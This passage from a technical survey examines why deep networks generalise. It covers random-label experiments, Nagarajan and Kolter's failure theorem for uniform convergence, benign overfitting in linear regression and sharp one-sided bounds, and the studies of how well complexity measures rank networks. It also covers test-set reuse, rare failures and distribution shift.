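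Memorising does not require a large network. Zhang and colleagues construct a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights that reproduces any labels on any n distinct inputs with d measurements. All n hidden units apply the same weight vector, which projects the inputs to n different numbers. Each unit has its own threshold, and the thresholds lie between these numbers, so that only one unit is active for the smallest number, two for the next, and so on. The output weights can then be set one at a time, from the smallest number to the largest, with each newly active unit's weight correcting the prediction for that number. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 measurements, this takes about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

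The experiment rules out any explanation that depends only on the architecture. For the class of all networks with a given architecture (and two labels instead of ten), Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum of 1, so the bound on the gap is vacuous. VC dimension and fat-shattering dimension fail for the same reason. Restricting the class to networks that gradient descent can reach does not help if the class still includes networks trained on random labels. The experiment also rules out uniform stability as an explanation. Uniform stability limits how much the loss on any example can change when one training example changes. It is a property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels, so a bound based on it must be at least 0.90, the gap on random labels, even when the labels are correct.

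Random-label experiments do not rule out bounds that use properties of the trained network, because those properties can differ between correct and random labels, as AlexNet's spectral complexity did. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists margins, norms, compression, priors, the geometry of the data and the bias of the algorithm as possible ingredients of such bounds.

### Bounds that grow with the training set

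Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether such bounds at least shrink as the training set grows. They trained five-layer fully connected networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, using stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. They stopped training when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, which makes networks trained on different amounts of data comparable.

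Test error fell as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. Two bounds that contain the product of the layers' spectral norms, including the one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, grew at least as fast as n^(0.68). At these rates, using 16 times as many examples divides the test error by 3.3 and multiplies the bounds by at least 6.6.

Both bounds have √n in the denominator, but their numerators grew faster. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^(0.4). The bounds divide each layer's distance by its spectral norm, which grows like n^(0.2) if the five layers share the growth of the product equally. The bounds should then grow with an exponent of about 1 + 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, which is close to the measured one. Using the median margin as the threshold γ adds 0.5 to the bound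 on the error rate, and the rest of the bound still grew as n^(0.48).

Measuring distance from a better reference point than the initial weights would not help either, because two networks that started from the same weights and trained on different samples also ended up further apart as n grew. Lei and Xie's non-vacuous bound for shallow networks depends on distance from the initial weights. Their experiments varied the width at a fixed n, so it is unclear whether the bound would shrink as fast as the test error as n grows.

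How the bounds change with n depends on the batch size. With batches of 32, the bounds fell as n^(−0.23), while test error fell as n^(−0.44). With 16,384 examples, larger batches made the bounds about 100 times smaller, although test error rose slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches add noise to the weights, which increases the norms without making the predictions worse. The trend also depends on depth. For a network with one hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds barely fell, at best as n^(−0.066), while test error fell as n^(−0.35). The bounds failed to follow the test error in all these settings, but they grew with n only in some of them.

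### The failure theorem

A different norm might do better than the ones in these bounds, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for problems in which no norm or other restriction on the class could give a useful bound. Their argument has four premises.

1. A uniform convergence bound must hold on a set of training samples with total probability at least 1 − δ, and its class must contain every predictor that the algorithm returns on those samples.
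2. The tightest such bound uses only these predictors. In the problems they construct, every one of them can have a population risk of at most a small ε.
3. The bound is two-sided, so it limits the absolute difference between L(f) and L̂(f) for every predictor in the class on every sample in the set.
4. For almost every sample S there is another sample S′, exactly as probable, on which the predictor trained on S gets every example wrong.

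If δ is at most 1/4, the set excludes at most a quarter of all samples S, and at most another quarter have an S′ outside the set. So for at least half of all samples, both S and S′ are in the set. For such a pair, the predictor trained on S has a population risk of at most ε but an error of 1 on S′. The bound must therefore be at least 1 − ε, which is nearly vacuous, even though every predictor in the class has low population risk.

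A linear classifier satisfies all four premises. Each input has a few informative measurements and d noisy ones. The informative part is 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noisy part is a normal vector, independent of the label, with variance 32/d in each measurement, so its squared length is about 32. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which sets them to the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the training examples.

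Let n = 10,000 and d = 10 million. The margins y f(x) work out as follows.

| Example | Informative part | Noisy part | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | random, standard deviation about 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier errs on a new example only if the noisy part falls below −4, which happens with probability about 0.00004. On a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise, which adds its squared length of 32 to the noisy part. Reversing the sign of the noise in every example of the training set S gives S′. Since the noise is symmetric and independent of the label, S′ is as probable as S, yet the classifier trained on S misclassifies all 10,000 examples in S′.

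The usual margin bound fails here too. The weights have norm 6√n and the inputs have norm 5.7, so at a margin of 32 the complexity term is 2 × 6 × 5.7/32, or about 2.1. This term stays at 2.1 for every n if d grows in proportion to n. By the theorem, refining the norm cannot fix this, because even the smallest possible class gives a bound of nearly 1.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained network. The two classes were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units learned to separate them, and its test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5). Moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label gives another valid sample, and the network misclassified every point in it. They conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall, with tiny distortions around the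 training points that hardly affect new data.

The theorem is about constructed problems, and its class contains only predictors that do well on new data. It does not show that uniform convergence fails for image classifiers trained on photographs. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) overstates the result by treating it as a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, on the grounds that such sets contain models that memorise noise.

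Premise 3 is the most vulnerable. A guarantee on test loss requires only L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + ε. On S′ the training risk is far above the population risk, so S′ violates only the opposite inequality, which the guarantee doesn't require. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that the failure is to underestimate a good predictor. A one-sided bound of ε holds trivially for the class in the theorem, since all its members have a population risk of at most ε, but showing this requires knowing the risks in advance. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that the theorem does not cover one-sided bounds, but reply that existing techniques are two-sided and that making them purely one-sided is hard.

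### Benign overfitting

Most replies to the theorem concern linear regression, where researchers can calculate exactly when overfitting is benign. Overfitting is benign when a predictor has training error below the noise level, often zero, but still predicts new data almost as well as possible. These studies usually analyse the minimum-norm interpolator, which has the smallest Euclidean norm of all the linear predictors that fit every training label exactly. Gradient descent on the squared loss finds this predictor when it starts from zero.

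Suppose the label is y = x₁ + noise, where x₁ has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. Each input also has ten million weak measurements, unrelated to the label, with variance 0.00001 each. All variables are normal and independent, and there are n = 10,000 examples. The weak measurements' variances add up to 100, and the vectors of weak measurements for different examples are almost orthogonal, so small changes to many weak weights can make the predictor fit any remaining error. The interpolator therefore puts almost the same weight on x₁ as ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared weight) does with a penalty of 100. That weight is 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99.

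The population risk is 0.2504, while the best possible is 0.25. The shrunken weight on x₁ adds 0.0001, and the fitted noise adds about 0.0003 because it is spread over ten million weights that barely affect the prediction for a new input. Bartlett and colleagues describe such predictors as the sum of a simple component that predicts and a spiky component that fits the noise.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives general conditions for this. The number of strong directions in the data and the ratio of the total variance to the largest variance must both be small compared with n. The effective number of weak directions, which is the square of the sum of their variances divided by the sum of their squared variances, must be large compared with n. In the example, n is 10,000 and these three quantities are 1, 101 and ten million.

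A predictor that fits noisy labels exactly has zero training risk, but its population risk is at least the noise level, so the gap never goes to zero. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that bounds on the gap must be vacuous for such predictors. This doesn't follow, since a bound of 0.26 would be nearly exact in the example. But the constants matter, because a bound that is too large by a factor of 2 stays at 0.5 however large n is and can't be used to show that the overfitting is benign.

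### Uniform convergence for a nearby predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that two-sided uniform convergence fails for interpolators, and prove it for the minimum-norm interpolator. They reject the assumption that the class must contain the trained predictor itself. Their method compares the trained predictor f̂ with a surrogate q that fits the training data less well but comes from a class with a small uniform bound:

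E[L(f̂) − L̂(f̂)] = E[L(f̂) − L(q)] + E[L(q) − L̂(q)] + E[L̂(q) − L̂(f̂)].

Uniform convergence bounds only the middle term, the surrogate's gap. For the minimum-norm interpolator, the surrogate is the minimum-norm interpolator fitted to the same training inputs with noiseless labels. In the regression example, the surrogate's population risk is 0.2501 and its training risk is about 0.25, because it does not fit the noise. The three terms are about 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.25, which add up to the original interpolator's gap of 0.2504.

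The same idea works for Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier. Setting the weights on the noisy measurements to zero leaves the classifier 2nu, which is the same for every sample. Its class has one member, so Hoeffding's inequality limits its gap to 0.012 with 95% confidence. Nagarajan and Kolter had noted that this stripped classifier has good bounds, but objected that these bounds do not explain why the original classifier generalises. Negrea and colleagues partly agree. They divide generalisation into a part that uniform convergence explains and a part that requires other tools. Here, the second part is handled by directly calculating how little the noisy weights affect new examples, using detailed knowledge of the distribution.

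### One-sided bounds with sharp constants

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, drop both the two-sidedness and the predictors that do not fit the data. They consider linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ B and zero training risk. If the inputs are normal, then with high probability every such predictor satisfies

L(f) ≤ (1 + a) · B² E‖x‖² / n,

where a is a correction that shrinks as n grows. Apart from this correction, the right-hand side is the square of the usual bound on Rademacher complexity, with a constant of exactly 1. In the regression example, the interpolator has a squared norm of about 26 and E‖x‖² is 101, so the leading term is 0.26, compared with the true risk of 0.2504. This bound recovers the known conditions for benign overfitting, and it covers every interpolator with a small norm. Koehler and colleagues regard that as an advantage over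 the surrogate argument, which does not show that a low norm is the reason for good predictions.

Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, extend the bound to predictors with any training risk. Leaving out lower-order terms, every linear predictor in the class satisfies

L(f) ≤ ( √L̂(f) + R )²,

where R is the expected Rademacher complexity. This has the same form as the theorem of Srebro and colleagues for smooth losses. Zhou and colleagues put the hidden factor in that theorem at 200,000 (ln n)³ and reduce it to 1 for normal data. With the old factor, the bound in the example would be about 40 million instead of 0.26.

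The proof uses Gordon's theorem, a comparison inequality for normal variables related to Slepian's lemma, to replace the n × d matrix of random inputs with two random vectors, one with n entries and one with d. In the simplified problem, √L̂(f) is close to √L(f) minus a term for how well f aligns with the vector of d entries. The largest value of that term over the class is the Rademacher complexity, up to lower-order terms.

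The result is sharp for ordinary least squares as well. With n = 10,000 examples, d = 5,000 measurements and noise variance σ², least squares has a training risk of about σ²/2 and a population risk of about 2σ². For all linear predictors in d dimensions, the bound takes the form

√L ≤ √L̂ + √(d/n) · √(L − σ²).

When L̂ = σ²/2 and d/n = 1/2, only L = 2σ² satisfies this inequality. A uniform bound therefore gives the exact risk here, even though the predictor is far from the best possible.

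The corrections are looser than the leading terms. Koehler and colleagues prove that the constant in a is at most 66. With that value and 95% confidence, their theorem applies to the regression example only with more than about 32,000 training examples. The version by Zhou and colleagues has smaller constants and gives a total bound of about 0.49 at n = 10,000. This is informative, since always predicting zero has a risk of 1.25.

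Gordon's theorem needs normal inputs, and Koehler and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to other distributions. In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) analyse benign overfitting directly, without a uniform bound over a class. They assume that the measurements in each input are independent and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. They show that the smallest norm needed to fit a leftover error with the weak measurements is almost proportional to the error's Euclidean length. The interpolator therefore behaves like least squares on the strong measurements, even if it minimises a norm other than the Euclidean one. This generality matters because optimisers such as Adam tend to find solutions that are small in other norms.

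In the Euclidean case with N weak measurements of variance s² each, the theorem requires the sample size n to be much larger than s²N and much smaller than N. The regression example satisfies this condition, since s²N is 100, n is 10,000 and N is ten million. For the interpolator with the smallest maximum weight, the lower limit on n becomes s²N², which is a billion in the example, so the theorem does not apply there.

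The result fails for the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Koehler and colleagues had shown that this interpolator can overfit benignly with normal inputs. Barzilai and Shamir prove that if the inputs are random signs times a constant, its excess risk can instead grow at least as fast as σ² ln n. The positive result therefore depends on the inputs being normal, even though random signs are a common distribution.

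### Bounds computed from the predictor alone

Bartlett and Long prove a limit that applies to bounds derived by any method, including uniform convergence. They consider bounds on the excess risk that depend only on the trained predictor, the number of examples n and δ, and that hold for a broad set of distributions. For the minimum-norm interpolator, every such bound must sometimes exceed a fixed constant while the true excess risk shrinks like 1/√n.

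The proof uses two situations that produce the same predictors. In one, the whole population consists of 10,000 inputs drawn once from a normal distribution, with fresh label noise each time an input is sampled. A sample of 10,000 examples then contains about 3,700 of these inputs exactly once. On each of them, the interpolator reproduces the noisy label, so its expected squared error on a new label for that input is twice the noise variance. The interpolator's excess risk is therefore at least 0.37 times the noise variance.

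In the other situation, the learner has about 6,300 examples, one for each distinct input in the earlier sample. The inputs are drawn fresh from the normal distribution, and each label is the average of a random number of noisy draws, as if some inputs had come up repeatedly. The interpolator has the same distribution as before, but now the overfitting is benign. A bound that depends only on the predictor must be large in both situations. Because the sample sizes differ, the theorem also assumes that the bound grows by at most a constant factor when the number of examples increases by up to a factor of two.

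This does not contradict the sharp bounds for normal data. Koehler and colleagues point out that their bound limits the gap, not the excess risk, and applies only to predictors with zero training risk. The two situations would differ in training risk, since no predictor can fit two different labels for the same input. Their assumption of normal inputs also excludes a population of 10,000 fixed points. However, their bound requires the learner to make assumptions about the distribution, while the classical bounds do not.

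### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the random-label experiments can be explained without a new theory. Wilson's polynomial of order 150, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, fits pure noise perfectly but also describes structured data reasonably well. A Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian regression method, reproduces the experiments with partly random labels on CIFAR-10. Wilson agrees that Rademacher complexity and VC dimension do not explain such cases, because both are large for any class that can fit noise. PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds can explain them, because these bounds depend on the trained predictor and not on the size of its class. Networks trained on real labels can be compressed to shorter descriptions than networks trained on random labels. One such bound guarantees an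 error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

Wilson's criticism of Rademacher complexity is fair for the class of all networks with a given architecture, but less so for norm-bounded classes with margins, whose bounds can also differ between real and random labels. The failure theorem also applies to description-length bounds, because they rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds in both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that their argument covers bounds that take a different value for each predictor, including PAC-Bayes bounds. For their linear classifier, a description-length bound must therefore be close to 1, so with 10,000 training examples, describing most of the trained classifiers takes about 29,000 bits in any language fixed in advance. The classifier without the noisy weights takes very few. As with the surrogate, the good bound applies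 to a simplified predictor, and someone still has to show that the original makes similar predictions.

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that description-length bounds are valid but object to Wilson's explanation. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a class to a small generalisation gap, whatever the data are like. Wilson's account relies instead on the simplicity of an individual predictor, which depends on the language used to describe it. The functions sin(ax), for instance, have a single parameter a but form a class with infinite VC dimension. Description-length bounds are also tight only when short descriptions fit the data, so the explanation depends on an assumption about the world, or about how people build datasets. Wilson cites evidence that real data tend to have short descriptions and that large networks favour them.

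The two sides largely agree on the mathematics, but they dispute whether a theorem that depends on this assumption explains generalisation or only shifts the question to why the assumption holds. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) takes the negative results as a sign that no single classical mechanism will explain every case, and calls for theorems that separate the cases a mechanism can explain from those it cannot.

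The other open disagreement is how far results for linear regression apply to neural networks. Sharp one-sided bounds show that uniform convergence can explain benign overfitting in at least one linear regression setting, which contradicts the broadest reading of Nagarajan and Kolter's title. These bounds depend on knowing that the norm of the weights is the right measure of complexity. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the corresponding measure for neural networks was still unknown, and the norms people have tried instead grew with n on MNIST.

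## What a bound on the gap leaves out

We can estimate how well a trained network will do on new data by counting its mistakes on labelled examples kept out of training. Hoeffding's inequality applies because the network was fixed without using these examples. With 10,000 of them, the true error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the measured one with 95% confidence, since √(ln 40/20,000) = 0.0136. This margin does not depend on how many weights the model has. Bounds computed from the training set are rarely as precise. For example, the guarantees that Zhu, Alur and Kang obtained for compressed language models were 6–11 points below the measured accuracy.

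### What a training-set bound adds

Nagarajan lists three reasons for wanting a generalisation bound: to explain why a method works, to predict how well a network will do, and to improve the training method. A test-set bound does not explain why a method works, because it amounts to stating that the network does well on unseen data because it did well on other unseen data.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) places the test set at one end of a range of theories. A test set gives a precise error rate for one network but predicts nothing about any other. The VC dimension of the architecture is at the other end. It ignores the data and wrongly predicts the effects of width and depth.

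Their example of an intermediate case is the support vector machine. If there are far more training examples than input measurements, VC dimension is enough to explain a low error. If the error stays low as the number of measurements grows past the number of examples, VC dimension no longer explains it, but the margin may. A bound based on the norm of the learned weights also holds, but multiplying the trained weights by 10 changes their norm without changing any predicted label, so a small norm cannot in itself cause the low error.

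Bounds can also guide the choice of predictor. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, minimising the bound for a hate-speech classifier produced a better prompt than searching for accuracy alone, although this is only one comparison.

Another advantage of a bound is that all the labelled data can go into training, as *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) points out. This gains little when data is plentiful. If the error falls as n^(−0.43), as Nagarajan and Kolter measured on MNIST, holding out a sixth of the examples raises it by only about 8%, say from 2% to 2.16%. The gain is larger with small datasets, but the bounds are also looser there. The hate-speech prompt had a bound of 0.468, whereas its test error of 0.112 on 80 unused comments would have given a limit of 0.23 at the same 90% confidence. If the only aim is to know the error of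 one predictor, a test set is usually the better choice.

Nagarajan also describes a way to estimate test error without extra labels. We train the same architecture twice, with different random initial weights and a different data order, and count how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled inputs. For several image classifiers, the disagreement rate closely matched the test error. The two rates match if the training runs are calibrated as a group. For example, among images that 90% of runs would label "cat" and 10% "dog", 90% must be cats and 10% dogs. Two runs then disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and one run is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 0.18. But checking the calibration requires labels.

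### Using one test set many times

If T networks are fixed in advance, a union bound shows that one test set of ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²) examples is enough to estimate all their error rates to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 18,400 examples for one network and 53,000 for a thousand. In practice, developers usually design each network after seeing the scores of earlier ones, so the formula no longer applies. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the size needed if every network gets a fresh test set, which is 53 million examples in total for a thousand networks.

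Reusing a test set can make accuracy look much higher than it is. Suppose the 10,000 test examples have two equally common labels, and a developer submits 1,000 predictors that guess at random and sees only their scores. The developer reverses the predictions of those that score below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote is right on about 60% of the test examples but on only 50% of new ones. If the 1,000 predictors had been fixed in advance, every score would be within 2.3 percentage points of the true accuracy, with 95% confidence. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that in the worst case the number of scores needed for a given overestimate grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

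Two methods from 2015 limit overfitting to held-out data that is used repeatedly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* gives an algorithm for checking many predictors, each chosen after seeing earlier results. The algorithm builds on differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the published answers. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best one so far.

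Reusing test sets seems to have done little harm to image benchmarks. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures, then tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3–15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11–14 on ImageNet, far more than sampling error can explain. Newer models generally lost less than older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed, whereas years of tuning on the old images should have made the newest models lose the most. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

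One explanation for this resilience is that developers respond mainly to new records, which has an effect similar to the Ladder's. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria, because each way of weighting them has its own record. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test set grows like ln k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of ln k, it grows like √k. For a million submissions, ln k is about 14 and √k is 1,000.

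Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. They submitted random "routers", which send each prompt to one of two language models, and combined them by majority vote. Depending on the version, the benchmark published either a submission's results on each task, if no earlier submission was as good on all tasks, or only new records in the overall score. The 90th percentile of the difference between scores on reused and fresh data, averaged over the benchmarks, was 8.4 points with per-task feedback and 4.1 points with overall records. The attacker's router came first on the reused data but not on the fresh data in 95% of trials with per-task feedback and 49% with overall records. These attacks took up to 32,768 submissions, and it is unknown how often ordinary development causes similar errors.

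### Do complexity measures rank networks correctly?

Even a vacuous bound could be useful if the complexity in it were larger for networks that generalise worse. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested 40 complexity measures on more than 10,000 image networks. For the main experiment on CIFAR-10, they used three values for each of seven settings, such as width, depth and learning rate, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss. A measure's score is the share of pairs of networks it ordered correctly minus the share it ordered wrongly, so a perfect measure scores 1 and an uninformative one 0.

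| Measure | Score over all pairs | Average score when only one setting varies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound with spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The right-hand column helps identify measures that score well by coincidence. A measure that reflected only network depth would score 0.36 over all pairs but 0.11 on average when one setting varies. The spectral bound, similar to that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, ordered about 77% of pairs wrongly. Sharpness, which measures how much small changes to the weights can raise the training loss, ordered about 74% correctly.

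Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averages hide failures. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks that differed in one setting. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction for at least one change of setting. This standard is severe, since a measure fails if it is wrong on just one of thousands of changes. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but all of them had difficulty predicting the effect of depth. Width was hard to test, because only 328 of the 4,000 width changes altered the gap by more than the noise.

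Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no measure can be accurate in all cases. Suppose a class has VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples. Any estimate of the error that depends only on the class, the training set and the learned predictor is then off by at least about 1/8 for at least 49% of the combinations of learning method and distribution that they consider.

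Seldin's example of a university with 2n students shows where the 1/8 comes from. Suppose a learner returns a rule that fits all n students in the sample. If the rule is the true one, its error is 0. If the birthdays of the other students are unrelated to the rule, its error is about 1/4. The estimate is computed from the same rule and sample in both cases, so it must be off by at least 1/8 in one of them. A held-out set avoids the problem because it supplies new data. Assumptions about the distribution or the learning method can also help, so the theorem does not rule out accurate bounds for particular problems.

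More recent studies have found that the measures are also unstable. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained the image network ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. With the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was around 0.1. Reducing the learning rate to 0.001 raised it to between 100,000 and a million but barely changed the test error. A PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to such settings, but it had nearly the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, whose test errors differed widely.

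Zhang and Louis also prove that, for networks whose output does not depend on the scale of their weights, two training schedules can produce the same predictor at every step but weights of very different size. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights must then give different values for identical predictors. One measure they tested did follow the test error across datasets and sample sizes. It is based on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training data. Since this probability does not depend on the optimiser, the measure cannot explain why one training method works better than another.

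They also criticise compression bounds, the source of many non-vacuous guarantees. In their experiments, most of the bound was the training error of the compressed network, which rose towards its test error as n grew. The complexity term hardly changed with n on either CIFAR-10 or MNIST. The bounds are valid, but their tightness does little to explain why the original network generalises.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested whether measures computed on clean CIFAR-10 images could identify the network with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images. On their scale, 0 is the best available choice and 1 the worst. A sharpness measure scored 0.13, accuracy on held-out clean images 0.18 and a random choice 0.39. The uncertainty intervals for the first two overlap, so there is no clear evidence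 that the best complexity measure beats held-out accuracy. Measures that ranked networks well on clean images also did not reliably do so on corrupted ones.

### A small gap with a high error

Nakai and colleagues note that choosing the network with the smallest gap can favour a less accurate one. Suppose one network has a training error of 0% and a test error of 8%, and another has 30% and 31%. The second has a gap of 1 percentage point instead of 8, but makes almost four times as many mistakes on new data. All three ranking studies largely avoid this problem by comparing networks that fit the training data almost perfectly, so that the gap nearly equals the test error. We can't tell from their results whether the measures would help to choose among networks with different training errors.

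Adding the training error to the bound on the gap identifies a network like the second one. Neither number can be used to detect rare failures or a change in the data.

### Rare failures

Jiang and colleagues mention guarantees for safety-critical uses as one benefit of understanding generalisation. A bound on average error gives only a weak safety guarantee. Suppose a network fails badly on one input in 100,000. This adds 0.00001 to its error rate, about 1/1,400 of the 0.0136 margin of error from 10,000 test examples. The test set has a 90% chance of containing no such input, yet a service that handles a billion inputs a day would produce 10,000 of these failures daily. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, we would need about 300,000 test examples with no failures.

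Giving the failure a higher loss doesn't solve the problem. If its loss is 100,000 times that of an ordinary mistake, it adds 1 to the average loss, which is no longer negligible. But the loss now ranges up to 100,000, so the margin from 10,000 examples grows to 1,360.

Failures may also be concentrated in one group of users. If that group supplies 1% of inputs and the network is wrong on all of them, the network's average error can still be as low as 1%. About 100 of the 10,000 test examples come from this group, enough to estimate its error to within 14 points. The margin grows to 20 points if the guarantee must hold for 100 such groups at once.

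### Dependent examples and changed distributions

The number of examples is misleading when they depend on each other, as tokens from the same document do. Suppose a test set has 10,000 video frames from 100 clips, and the network gets either all or none of the frames in each clip right. The test set then contains only 100 independent examples, and the margin is 13.6 points instead of 1.4. Nakai and colleagues give a similar warning about one of their test sets, which contains sequences of gradually altered versions of the same image.

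Deployment data can also differ from training data, as with strings longer than any in the training set. Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution after deployment. Let Δ be the smallest share of examples that we would have to replace to turn P into Q, known as the total variation distance. For a loss in [0, 1], replacing a share Δ of the examples raises the average loss by at most Δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F therefore satisfies

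L_Q(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2R̂(ℓ∘F) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) + Δ,

where L_Q(f) is the average loss under Q. Suppose the shopper's rule mislabels 12% of the mangoes at the usual stall. At a new stall, 80% of the mangoes come from the same source and 20% are a variety that the old stall never sold. Then Δ is 0.2, and the error at the new stall could be anything from 9.6% to 29.6%. Tasting more mangoes at the old stall shrinks the other terms but not Δ.

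The learner usually doesn't know Δ, because it depends on both distributions, including the labels. Unlabelled mangoes from the new stall would show that some look different, but not whether the rule misclassifies them. With enough labelled mangoes from that stall, the shopper could measure the error directly and would not need the bound.

Recht and colleagues faced this difficulty even though they had closely copied the original procedure, because nobody has a precise definition of either image distribution. The best ImageNet model had an error of 17.1% on the 50,000 original images, which gives an upper limit of 17.7% on its expected error with 95% confidence. Its error on the new images was 27.8%. If reuse of the original images had no effect, Δ was at least about 0.09, but estimating this required collecting and labelling the new images.

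Total variation is also a crude distance, because slightly blurring every image can make Δ equal to 1 and the bound vacuous, even if the blur hardly affects the predictions. If the loss changes by at most c times the distance between two examples, we can replace Δ by c times the average distance that the examples have to move to turn P into Q. *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* (2022) uses the same kind of Lipschitz condition to relate generalisation error to a distance between distributions. For deep networks, the known upper bounds on c are often large. In the earlier ten-layer example, the product of spectral norms is 1,024, so moving the images by an average distance of 0.01 adds about 10 to the bound.
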